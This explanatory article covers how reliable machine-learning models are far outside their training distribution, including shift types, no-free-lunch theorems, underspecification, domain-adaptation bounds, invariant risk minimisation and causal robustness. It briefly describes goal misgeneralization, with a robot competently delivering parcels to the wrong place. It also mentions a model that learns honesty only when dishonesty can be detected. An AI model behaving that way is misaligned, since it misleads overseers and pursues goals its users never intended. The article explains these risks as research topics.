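# Reliability of learned models far outside their training distribution

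## What it means to be far outside the training distribution

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples. To build one that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, engineers collect X-rays that doctors have already labelled, and an algorithm adjusts millions of numbers in the function until its outputs agree with most of the labels. Statisticians treat the source of the examples, such as one hospital's archive, as a probability distribution, called the training distribution, and each example as a random draw from it. An input that is improbable or impossible under the training distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD). The model still returns an output for such an input, in the same format as for any other. Whether that output is reliable matters to statisticians, safety engineers, and people who worry about how AI systems will act in situations that their training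 never included.

### What a test score measures

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label, $f$ for the model and $L$ for a loss, a number that grows with the size of the mistake. Training looks for an $f$ with a low average loss on $n$ examples:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Engineers want a low expected loss on new draws from the training distribution $P$. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) state the textbook result that, given enough independent draws from $P$, the average loss approaches the expected loss. Because a flexible function can memorise its training examples, engineers also measure the loss on a test set of further draws from $P$ that the algorithm never uses.

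A held-out test estimates a model's error on $P$, the distribution the test examples came from. Suppose an X-ray model errs on 2% of 10,000 held-out films. That is a good estimate of its error on new films from the same archive. A second hospital, with another scanner and older patients, has a different distribution $Q$. The test score doesn't depend on $Q$, so the error there could be 2% or 40%. People often have good reasons to expect a score to hold on a new distribution, but those reasons come from outside the test, such as knowing that the two scanners are the same make.

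Any difference between $P$ and $Q$ is a distribution shift. The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as $P(x)P(y\mid x)$ or $P(y)P(x\mid y)$, so one can classify shifts by which factor changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives compact definitions. Under covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. For example, people write different posts on two social networks, but a given post probably expresses the same sentiment on both. Under prior-probability shift, also known as label shift, $P(y)$ changes but $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same, as when influenza cases multiply in January but the symptoms are the usual ones. Under concept shift, $P(y\mid x)$ changes, as when the same monthly rent is considered cheap in one city and expensive in another.

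The terminology is inconsistent. Tamang and colleagues use "semantic shift" both for a changed relation and for the arrival of a new class, such as a fox shown to a classifier that can only answer "dog" or "cat". Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024) point out in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* that the shifts can also occur together.

Some shifts only change the proportions of familiar things. If a tenth of the training photographs were night scenes and half of the new ones are, the model at least had night scenes to learn from. Inputs outside the support of the training distribution $P$ are harder. The support is, roughly, the set of inputs with non-zero probability. (For continuous inputs each point has probability zero, so the exact definition, given in Chen and Xia's *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), requires every open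 neighbourhood of the point to have positive probability.) Chen and Xia note that the distribution of labels given the input is arbitrary outside the support. Changing it in any way leaves $P$ unchanged, so no amount of sampling from $P$ will reveal it.

Even theory designed to handle distribution shift has trouble when the supports of $P$ and $Q$ do not match. A standard type of bound limits the error on $Q$ to the sum of the error on $P$, a distance between the two input distributions, and a term for how much the labelling rules differ. With mismatched supports, that last term has no definite value. Chen and Xia fix this by comparing each new input mainly with nearby training inputs. Their method requires labelled samples from both $P$ and $Q$, and a model whose output changes at a bounded rate.

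### Reliability and average accuracy

Average accuracy doesn't show which cases a model gets wrong or how serious those errors are. A model that is right 98% of the time may be wrong on 40% of the cases in a group that makes up 5% of the population, and right on everyone else. In a clinic that serves only this group, its accuracy would be 60%, without any change in its predictions. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that in medical imaging, minimising average error can leave a model poor on particular subgroups even when the training data represent the conditions of use.

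Safety engineers therefore call a system reliable if its failure rate stays below a stated tolerance over a stated set of conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The paper is about AI agents, which are language models that take actions through software tools, and it uses "reliability" more broadly to cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. These properties can be quite separate from accuracy. For example, the paper defines outcome consistency as $(2\hat p-1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of repeated runs of a task that succeed, so an agent that fails every time scores a perfect 1 and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0.

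They also keep their safety score out of the overall average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score well. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern as common among agents, with most failures benign and a few catastrophic.

A failure region is a set of inputs or situations on which a model's error or harm exceeds the stated tolerance, such as the 5% group above. A failure region that is small under the training distribution has little effect on the test score, but after a shift it can make up most of what the model receives.

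### Several ways of being far

An input can be far from the training data simply because it is rare. A driver-assistance model trained on camera footage from Athens will have a few minutes of snow in its training data, because it snows there some winters. Snow is therefore within the support of the training distribution, but the model was trained on very few examples of it.

An input can also be far outside the training distribution because one variable falls outside the range in the training data. Tamang and colleagues mention models that predict electricity demand from time of use, temperature and humidity, and that fail when the climate changes. On a day hotter than any in the historical data, such a model has to extrapolate from cooler days.

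A third is a new combination of familiar parts. In an illustration from the same survey, the training photographs show a dog in front of grass, and the later photograph shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The training data may include many dogs and many raincoats, but never together. Ten properties with ten values each give ten billion combinations, so any realistic dataset leaves most of them out.

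A situation can also be new when the individual inputs are familiar. Instacart, a grocery delivery company, used a model to predict whether a given shop would have a given item in stock. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reported that the accuracy of the company's item-availability metric fell from 93% to 61% from mid-March 2020, as customers emptied the shelves of toilet paper and eggs. The shops and products were the same as in February, but the customer behaviour that linked them to availability had changed. Instacart cut its training window from several weeks to at most ten days and refreshed its predictions every hour instead of every three, and by June accuracy had recovered to about 85%.

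An input can be far outside the training distribution in one of these senses but not another, so being out-of-distribution is a matter of direction as well as degree. *Broadening the training set for alignment* (Seth Herd, 2026) illustrates this with a network that Herd's former lab trained to recognise forks. If the training forks have three or five tines, a four-tined fork falls in a gap between familiar examples. A six-tined fork is outside the training range in its number of tines but ordinary in every other respect. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a transparent table against the light, is unusual in several respects at once. All three are out-of-distribution, but the term doesn't distinguish between these cases.

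### Why geometry does not settle the boundary

A common definition distinguishes interpolation from extrapolation using the convex hull of the training data, which is the smallest convex shape that contains all the points, like a rubber band stretched around nails in a board. Under this definition, a model interpolates when a new point falls inside the hull and extrapolates when it falls outside. A common intuition is that models interpolate well and extrapolate badly.

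Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in high dimensions practically every new point falls outside the convex hull of the training data. They start from a theorem of Bárány and Füredi about points spread uniformly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point lands inside the hull of $N$ earlier ones tends to 1 if $N$ exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 0 if $N$ is smaller. At $d=100$ the threshold is about eleven trillion points. The training set of CIFAR, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, and the threshold for that many dimensions would be near $10^{459}$.

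*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) offers the intuition that in high dimensions, nearly all of a shape's volume lies close to its surface. Points spread through such a shape are like points scattered around the rim of a disc, where each point lies outside the convex hull of the others, however many there are.

Real images do not fill a ball uniformly, but the number of samples needed to keep new points inside the training hull can grow exponentially even when the data lie on a much simpler surface inside pixel space. Balestriero and colleagues found this growth for data on a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions. The growth depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data. New images can also fall outside the hull in a network's internal representation, where classes are neatly separated. The same researchers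 tested random selections from the 512 internal dimensions of a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs. With 10 dimensions, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the training hull, compared with 26% with 20 dimensions and 1% with 30.

Image classifiers still do well on those test images, so hull membership is nearly useless for predicting success, as the paper concludes. But an ordinary test image is a fresh draw from $P$, so it lies within the distribution's support even when it falls outside the hull of a particular training sample. Good performance on such images therefore doesn't show that networks cope well with unfamiliar inputs in general. Distance from the hull also still matters somewhat. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) compares CIFAR images with randomly shuffled versions of the same pixels. Both kinds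 of test point fall outside their training hulls, but the real images lie much closer.

### The distribution of a language model

The boundary is even harder to draw for language models. Almost any paragraph that a user types appears nowhere in the training text, yet models handle most of these paragraphs without trouble. New wording alone therefore does not put a text far outside the training distribution. The criterion has to be some looser kind of similarity to the training text, and there is no agreed definition of it.

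A commenter on Herd's post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, had been asking researchers about this difficulty for a couple of years and did not know of "any good way to think about the shape of the distribution". The idea is clear enough for a function over the real numbers, but sequences of tokens have no natural order of meaning, so it is unclear how one could lie beyond the others. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model itself, struck the commenter as circular, because "unfamiliar to the model" is what the term was supposed to explain. It probably is circular as a definition, but whether such a score predicts errors is an empirical question. The builders of OOD detectors, components that score how unlike the training data an input is, are betting that some score does. The commenter did not think the problem was hopeless, since some inputs seem clearly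 inside the distribution and others clearly outside.

Herd replied that nobody seems to know, but tentatively suggested that the relevant dimensions include very abstract ones, such as honesty, and that training determines in complicated ways how finely a model divides them. A model trained to be honest may represent honesty in general separately from honesty when someone can detect dishonesty, and the training may act on the narrower one.

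Developers often do not disclose what their models were trained on, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that this makes it hard to state which target distributions the training covered. The target distribution also changes, because users adapt their prompts to a model's outputs and later training changes the model again.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) shows how much effort it takes to create a clear case of out-of-distribution input. The experimenters trained a small character-level model on short stories generated by GPT-4, which should contain practically no typos, and then put a single typo into each of a chosen share of the words. Misspelt words are out-of-distribution for this toy model, but they would not be for a model trained on much of the internet.

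A foundation model also has more than one training distribution, because it is trained in stages. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, list the usual stages as pretraining on a huge body of text, fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and responses, and post-training on data such as people's preferences between answers. The data from one stage can cover an input that the data from another does not. Their example is a coding request in an unusual format, which may be covered in pretraining but not in fine-tuning. A model that gets such a request wrong has the relevant knowledge but fails to follow the instruction.

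### Incompetence and misdirected competence

Outside its training distribution, a model can lose its skills, or it can keep them but use them to do the wrong thing. For example, a delivery robot might be trained in an office building where the post room is always at the end of the east corridor. In a new building with the post room elsewhere, it might run into walls, or it might avoid every obstacle but still take the parcels to the end of the east corridor. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a model pursues an unintended goal in a new setting even though its training feedback was correct.

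Both robots score zero if we count delivered parcels, but they call for different precautions. A robot stuck against a wall is easy to notice and does limited damage. The one that moves smoothly looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the parcels should go, and making it more capable only gets the parcels to the wrong place faster. Incompetence can also be hard to see, especially in text. Wang and colleagues stress that models often fail silently, giving a fluent wrong answer when admitting ignorance would have been more useful.

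"Is this model reliable out of distribution?" therefore has no answer as it stands. It needs a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions that the model may face, a level of harm above which an outcome counts as a failure, and a tolerated failure rate $\varepsilon$. If $F$ is the failure region, the set of situations in which harm exceeds the chosen level, then reliability is the claim that

$$Q(F)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } Q\in\mathcal{Q}.$$

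A test set drawn from $P$ supports this claim only for $P$. Extending the claim to any other distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ requires an assumption about how that distribution relates to $P$, and for a language model, specifying $\mathcal{Q}$ is itself an unsolved problem. A claim that a model is reliable should therefore state which inputs it covers, at what tolerance, and under which assumptions.

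## Why training data cannot settle behaviour elsewhere, and which assumptions could

How much such an assumption has to supply is easiest to see in an example small enough to count.

### Counting the functions that fit

Suppose someone wants to learn which mushrooms are poisonous from three features that fully determine the answer: whether the cap is red or brown, whether the stem has a ring, and whether the gills are white or dark. That makes $2^3=8$ kinds of mushroom. The local wood contains all four brown-capped kinds but only one red-capped kind, which has no ring and dark gills. An expert labels these five. Each of the other three kinds could be poisonous or edible, so $2^3=8$ functions agree with all of the expert's labels and differ only on the three unlabelled kinds.

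A learning algorithm has to give some answer for each of the three missing kinds. Whatever it answers, one of the eight functions makes all three answers right, three functions make one answer wrong, three make two wrong, and one makes all three wrong. The average error over the eight functions is therefore 50%, the same as for tossing a coin or always answering "edible". A held-out test on more mushrooms from the same wood doesn't help, because they belong to the five familiar kinds, and a model can get a perfect score on those whichever of the eight functions is true.

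*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses a similar example, with bowls of oatmeal, to introduce a theorem that David Wolpert published in its best-known form in 1996. Wolpert allowed noisy labels and any finite number of possible inputs, and measured what he called off-training-set error, which is the error on inputs that do not occur in the training set. If there are two possible labels and we average uniformly over all possible relations between inputs and labels, every algorithm has an expected off-training-set error of exactly 1/2. Wolpert concluded, among other things, that cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the candidate model that scores best on held-out data, has no more formal justification than choosing the one that scores worst.

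The standard reply is that the world is not a uniform draw from all possible functions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who showed that the uniform average amounts to assuming that the next label is always fifty-fifty, however many examples one has already seen. In a world like that there is nothing to learn, as *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) also notes, so all algorithms do equally badly. Wolpert accepted that some algorithms work better than others in practice, but he thought their users had to justify the belief that the world favours their algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert had to justify the uniform average too, and never did. They seem right. A weaker claim still holds, because it needs no averaging. Every algorithm that takes only data as its input does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well.

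How well an algorithm predicts beyond its training data therefore depends on how well its inductive bias matches the real world. Inductive bias is whatever makes the algorithm prefer one function over others that fit the data equally well. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses this match as an inner product, which is roughly the sum, over all functions, of the weight the algorithm gives each function times that function's probability in the real world.

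A preference for simple functions is the most popular candidate for a good bias. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) studies an algorithm that favours functions a short computer program can compute, and proves that it does well on simple problems. The proof requires a broad enough set of training examples, and the paper includes a case where the result fails because the examples are badly chosen. This condition matters here because a model used far from its training distribution has only examples from one narrow region. The paper also notes that all algorithms still perform equally well under some non-uniform distributions over functions, so assuming that the world has some regularities isn't enough.

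### Identical training, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested whether the strong inductive biases of real learning algorithms lead them to choose the same function every time. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that score about equally well on the training distribution. Such models can still behave differently elsewhere.

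The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the initial weights. On ordinary test images they averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The team then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe behaviour that the ordinary test leaves out. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Ordinary test scores were practically useless for predicting which copies would do best under stress. A larger model, first trained on 300 million images, got 55.5% of the pixelated images right. But its copies also varied more in accuracy under stress, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points on low-contrast images compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

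The 56-point drop shared by all the ResNet copies is much larger than the spread between them, and the random seed doesn't explain it. Underspecification is therefore only part of the reason image classifiers fail on distorted images. It makes failures hard to predict because evidence about one copy of a model doesn't fully apply to another.

The same thing happened with ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on this camera than on the ordinary test set, though there were only 287 such photographs. On the four familiar camera types, the probabilities given by two of the copies matched the actual frequency of disease about equally well, but on the new camera the two copies differed clearly. A clinic that chose between these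 copies by their test scores would be choosing arbitrarily for patients photographed with the new camera.

Language models gave similar results. The team made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, that rate how similar two sentences are. On the ordinary test, their ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. For professions such as nursing, the team then measured how much closer each version rated a sentence about someone in that profession to one about a woman than to one about a man. The correlation between this gap and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions. Some versions relied much more heavily on a gender stereotype than others.

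The simplest epidemic model gives the clearest example. In it, an infected person transmits the disease at a rate $\beta$ and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so early case counts determine this difference but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. For example, $\beta=0.7$ with $D=2$ and $\beta=0.3$ with $D=10$ both give growth of 0.2 per day, but about 4.5% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 30% at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that forecasts of the peak could differ by orders of magnitude and depended on the value of $D$ at which the fitting procedure started. They had generated the case counts from the same model they were fitting, so the differences did not come from using the wrong model.

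They distinguish this from cases where the best-scoring model is bound to be wrong elsewhere. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the surgical ink that doctors drew around lesions they already thought were cancerous. Because the ink reflects the doctor's judgement, any model with the best possible test score would have to use it, whatever the random seed. Collecting more photographs from the same clinics would not have fixed either problem.

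### A bound on the error elsewhere

It may help to know something about the new distribution. Unlabelled inputs are often cheap: a second hospital may have thousands of X-rays on file that nobody has had time to label. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what such inputs can contribute when there are two possible labels. Write $e_P(f)$ for the error rate of a model $f$ on the training distribution $P$, $e_Q(f)$ for its error rate on the new distribution $Q$, and $\mathcal{H}$ for the class of models that the algorithm chooses from. Then

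$$e_Q(f)\;\le\; e_P(f)+\tfrac12\,d(P,Q)+\lambda .$$

The divergence $d(P,Q)$ measures how differently the two sets of inputs can look to models in the class. To calculate it, take any two models $g$ and $g'$ in $\mathcal{H}$ and compare how often they disagree with each other on inputs from $P$ and from $Q$. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair produces:

$$d(P,Q)=2\sup_{g,g'\in\mathcal{H}}\bigl|\Pr_P[g\neq g']-\Pr_Q[g\neq g']\bigr| .$$

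One can estimate this from unlabelled inputs, though doing so adds a term to the bound that shrinks as the samples grow. The last term, $\lambda$, is the error of the best joint predictor, that is, the smallest value of $e_P(g)+e_Q(g)$ that any single model $g$ in the class achieves.

To prove the bound, let $g^*$ be the best joint predictor. When $f$ is wrong about an input from $Q$, either $g^*$ is also wrong or the two models disagree, so $e_Q(f)$ is at most $e_Q(g^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement on $Q$. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on $P$ plus $\tfrac12 d(P,Q)$, by the definition of the divergence. The two models can disagree on $P$ only when at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most $e_P(f)+e_P(g^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

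Suppose an X-ray model errs on 2% of films at its own hospital. The largest gap in disagreement between the two hospitals is 0.40, and some model in the class errs on 1% of films at the first hospital and 2% at the second. The bound is

$$0.02+0.40+0.03=0.45 .$$

The true error at the second hospital may well be 3%, but the bound guarantees only that it is at most 45%, which is slightly better than tossing a coin.

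The bound gets weaker as the two sets of inputs become easier to tell apart. The divergence is at most 2, and it reaches 2 if some pair of models in the class always agrees on $P$ and always disagrees on $Q$. Half the divergence is then 1, so the bound on the error rate is at least 1, which makes it vacuous. If the class is flexible enough, this happens whenever its models can separate the two distributions perfectly, for example because the second hospital's scanner prints a logo in the corner of every film. The logo might not affect the model the hospital uses. But the bound must hold for every model in the class, including any that would fail because of the logo, so a vacuous bound is no evidence that a particular model will fail.

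The other difficulty is that nobody can measure $\lambda$ without labels from $Q$. One family of methods trains a network so that its internal representations of the two sets of inputs have the same distribution, which makes the measurable terms of the bound small. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives a small example in which such a method reaches the best possible value of its training objective while its error on the new distribution is arbitrarily bad. To see how, suppose a classifier is trained on labelled photographs of cats and dogs and then used on unlabelled sketches. The network could give sketches of dogs the same representations as photographs of cats, and sketches of cats the same representations as photographs of dogs. If both classes are equally common, the distributions match perfectly and every sketch gets the wrong label.

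### Why a cleverer algorithm does not remove the assumptions

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) bears on whether the bound is just loose, so that a smarter algorithm could do without some of its terms. It examines three assumptions that researchers commonly make: that the divergence between the two sets of inputs is small, that some model in the class does well on both distributions, and that there is covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not.

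Covariate shift is the most popular of the three assumptions, but it guarantees very little on its own. In one counterexample, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line from 0 to 1. The training inputs are the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the new inputs are the even-numbered points, all with label 1. The available models are cut-offs that answer 1 to the left of some position and 0 to the right. No input occurs in both sets, so the relation between input and label never changes, and covariate shift holds. Packing the points more densely can also make the divergence between the sets as small as one likes. But a model that fits the training data answers 0 almost everywhere, so it is wrong about nearly every new input. Covariate shift and a small divergence are not enough here because no available model does well on both sets.

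The theorems generalise this. A small divergence and a good joint predictor are together enough for learning to succeed, but covariate shift with only one of them is not. In that case, under broad conditions on the class of models, every learning algorithm has a case where its error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2, however many labelled training examples and unlabelled new inputs it receives. The proof constructs two ways of labelling the new inputs that agree on all the training inputs and are opposite everywhere else. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases, so its output is the same and its two error rates add up to 1, which means at least one of them is 1/2 or more. In the mushroom example, the unlabelled inputs correspond to any number of red-capped mushrooms shown to someone who isn't told which are poisonous.

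A natural response to covariate shift is to reweight the training data, so that examples that resemble the new inputs count for more. The same paper shows how this can backfire. Let the training inputs be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 1 up to 0.7, label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and label 1 above 0.9, and let all the new inputs lie above 0.9. The best cut-off for the unweighted training data is 0.7, which gives the answer 0 for every new input. Reweighting moves the cut-off to 1 and changes all those answers to 1. If the new inputs have label 1, reweighting reduces the error from 100% to zero, and if they have label 0 it raises the error from zero to 100%. The available data are the same either way. (With label 0 the relation between input and label has changed, but one can get the same reversal under covariate shift by placing the new inputs between the training inputs.)

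These constructions keep the two sets of inputs apart, but the paper points out that giving every new input some tiny probability under the training distribution would not change the outcome, because a realistic sample would almost never contain it. Ben-David and Urner add, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, that even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related, the number of samples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, though most of those samples can be unlabelled inputs from the new distribution.

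### Known forms and symmetries

Scientists and engineers do extrapolate successfully, by relying on assumptions much stronger than covariate shift. One is a known functional form. If a spring stretches in proportion to the load, a few measurements with small weights are enough to determine the constant of proportionality and calculate the stretch for a weight that nobody has tried. This works until the load is heavy enough to deform the spring, because the stretch is then no longer proportional to the load.

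Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, a set of Columbia University slides, presents a theorem by Ge and colleagues that makes this precise. Suppose the probability of each label given the input has a known form with unknown parameters, and the same parameter values apply under both distributions. Then ordinary training on $n$ examples from $P$ has, under certain conditions, an excess loss on $Q$ of at most about

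$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\bigl(I_Q\,I_P^{-1}\bigr)}{n}.$$

Here $I_P$ and $I_Q$ are Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely data from each distribution determine the parameters. The guarantee is good if the training data are informative about every parameter that matters on $Q$. Case counts from the early phase of an epidemic fail this test because they contain almost no information about changes in $\beta$ and $1/D$ that leave their difference the same. As a result, $I_P$ is nearly singular and its inverse is very large. A correct form is therefore useful only if the training data can also determine its parameters.

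Symmetry is another such assumption. A tissue sample under a microscope has no right way up, so rotating the image doesn't change the diagnosis. If a model is built to give the same output for every rotation of an image, it is wrong about a rotated image exactly when it is wrong about the original. It therefore has the same error rate on rotated slides as on the unrotated slides in its training distribution, even if it was never trained on a rotated one. This guarantee is exact but covers only rotations.

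If gill colour makes no difference in the mushroom example, the ringless red-capped mushroom with white gills must have the same label as the one with dark gills, which grows in the wood. The two ringed red-capped kinds must also share a label, though nobody knows which. This assumption cuts the eight possible functions to two. The data offer some support for it if each pair of brown-capped kinds that differs only in gill colour has the same label. But the data from the wood cannot show whether gill colour is also irrelevant for red caps.

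Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that a model extrapolates only if its computation matches the process that generated the data. They stress that building structure into a model works only where the designer chose the right structure. For example, a digit classifier that ignores rotation can't distinguish a 6 from a 9.

### Relations that stay stable across environments

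Usually nobody can write down the form or the symmetries of a problem. A weaker hope is that some relations in the data are stable because they reflect causes, while others depend on circumstances, and that an algorithm can separate them by comparing data from several environments, such as several hospitals. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in 2019, is the best-known attempt. It looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input such that one and the same classifier $w$ on top of it is the best possible one in every training environment:

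$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\sum_{e}R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{v}R_e(v\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every environment } e,$$

where $R_e$ is the expected loss in environment $e$. In practice the algorithm replaces this constraint with a penalty that is easier to compute.

In their main experiment, a model had to tell from an image whether a handwritten digit was below five. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the shape of a digit predicts its label 75% of the time. They also coloured the digits so that colour predicted the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in another, and 10% in the test environment. A model that relies on colour alone averages 85% accuracy in training, more than the 75% possible from shape alone, but gets 10% in the test. The constraint excludes colour because the best prediction from colour differs between the two training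 environments, while the best prediction from shape is the same in both. The new method reached about 67% accuracy in the test environment, compared with 17% for ordinary training.

This example was built to suit the method. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that, in a linear setting, the method can be relied on only if there are more training environments than dimensions along which the unstable features vary. With fewer environments, some combination of unstable features can look stable in all of them by accident, and a model that uses it can satisfy the constraint. Photographs vary in many ways, and few datasets have more than a handful of environments. The results are worse for non-linear models. A model can come very close to satisfying the constraint on the training environments and still behave like an ordinarily trained model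 in any environment different enough from them, which is the case the method was meant to handle.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on invariant risk minimisation, compared it and similar methods with ordinary training in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Their test suite, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each divided into several domains. They left out one domain at a time, trained on the others, and tested on the missing one. Every method used the same network architecture and got the same amount of tuning. With these controls, no method beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average. Many of the gains reported earlier apparently came from differences in tuning and set-up.

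DomainBed shows that a method with a good theoretical motivation can bring almost no benefit when nobody has checked its assumptions for the data in question. It doesn't show that stable relations are useless, because the datasets may have had too few environments to reveal them, or the shifts between environments may not have been of the kind that these methods address. Wang and colleagues list several assumptions that such methods make. Invariance methods need to know which environment each example came from, and need invariances that carry over to new environments. Distributionally robust optimisation, which trains for the worst case within a specified set of distributions, needs the real shift to lie in that set. Domain generalisation methods assume that the training domains span the variation the model will meet in use.

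### What robustness to many shifts would require

Comparing a few environments may not be enough to find the causal relations, but a model can't be robust to a large enough set of shifts without them. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They represent the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a graph of variables with arrows from causes to effects and a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. A shift is either an intervention that changes one or more variables by a fixed rule, such as setting a variable to a certain value, or a random mixture of such interventions. An agent makes a decision for each shift, and its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best achievable.

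Their main theorem is that if an agent's regret is zero under all such shifts, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that influence its utility. If the regret is small, the decisions determine these approximately, with an error that grows in proportion to the regret, and the recovered graph may omit some weak causal links. The result holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced ones in which a variable has no effect on expected utility. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out a good decision for each shift.

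The proof recovers the probabilities by finding the mixtures of shifts at which the agent changes its decision. For example, suppose an agent takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 50%. If the ordinary chance of rain is $r$, a shift that forces rain with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves the weather alone raises the chance to $p+(1-p)r$. If an optimal agent starts taking the umbrella at $p=0.375$, then $0.375+0.625\,r=0.5$, so $r$ must be 0.2. An observer can work this out from the agent's decisions without any weather data. Causal links can be found in a similar way. Forcing the air pressure down should change what the agent does, but pushing down a barometer's needle should not, although pressure and needle predict rain about equally well in ordinary weather.

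The theorem applies only to an agent that does well under every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable, and no existing system comes close to that. A model that copes with three or four kinds of shift may well do so without any causal model. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter the environment, which is true of classifying an image but not of driving a car. And "learned a causal model" here means that one could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions under all the shifts, even if the agent contains no explicit graph.

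The theorem shows that very broad robustness can't come from samples of a single distribution alone. Richens and Everitt point out that even unlimited data about two correlated variables generally don't reveal which causes which. An agent that is robust to interventions on both must have got that information from somewhere else, such as experiments, data from several environments, or an inductive bias that happened to be right.

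### Guarantees that depend on a model of the problem

Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose to solve the no-free-lunch puzzle by treating a learning algorithm as having two inputs: the data, and a model of the problem that someone has chosen, such as a class of functions. One can then reasonably ask the algorithm to do as well as possible relative to that model. Cross-validation meets this standard, unlike its opposite, so in this sense it is the better method. They discuss learning in general, but the idea suits distribution shift well. The theorems rule out a guarantee for a new distribution that rests on the training data alone, but they allow guarantees of the form "if the spring obeys this law, the error is at most so much". Such a guarantee is as trustworthy as the law it assumes.

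Even without a guarantee, a neural network may extrapolate correctly because its inductive bias happens to suit the problem. The theorems don't imply that this is unlikely. The 50% average in the mushroom example comes from weighting eight functions equally, and their real weights could be very unequal. How often the biases of real networks suit real problems is an empirical question.

No such bias can help with inputs that depend on facts missing from the training data. Wang and colleagues argue that adjusting a model's parameters will not let it answer a question about an event after its training unless the new data contain the answer. They sketch an argument rather than give a full proof, but the point is nearly self-evident for facts of this kind.

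The most direct remedy is to label a few examples from the new distribution. In their 2009 paper, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues also show how to weigh a few new labelled examples against many old ones. A few labels help most when assumptions have already narrowed the possibilities. In the mushroom example, if gill colour makes no difference, the expert can settle all the remaining cases by labelling one ringed red-capped mushroom.

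## What a neural network computes far from its data

The training data do not determine the labels outside their support, but a trained network still computes a specific function there. That function depends on the network's architecture and training, and for the common kinds of network, researchers can say a good deal about its shape.

### A patchwork of straight pieces

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) uses $r(z)=\max(0,z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A graph of its output against a single input is flat on one side of some point and a straight slope on the other.

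A network with one input and one layer of these units adds up such bent lines. The sum can bend only where one of the units bends, and it is straight everywhere else. For example, this small network, with weights chosen by hand, approximates $x^2$ between $-3$ and $3$:

$$f(x)=r(x)+2r(x-1)+2r(x-2)+r(-x)+2r(-x-1)+2r(-x-2).$$

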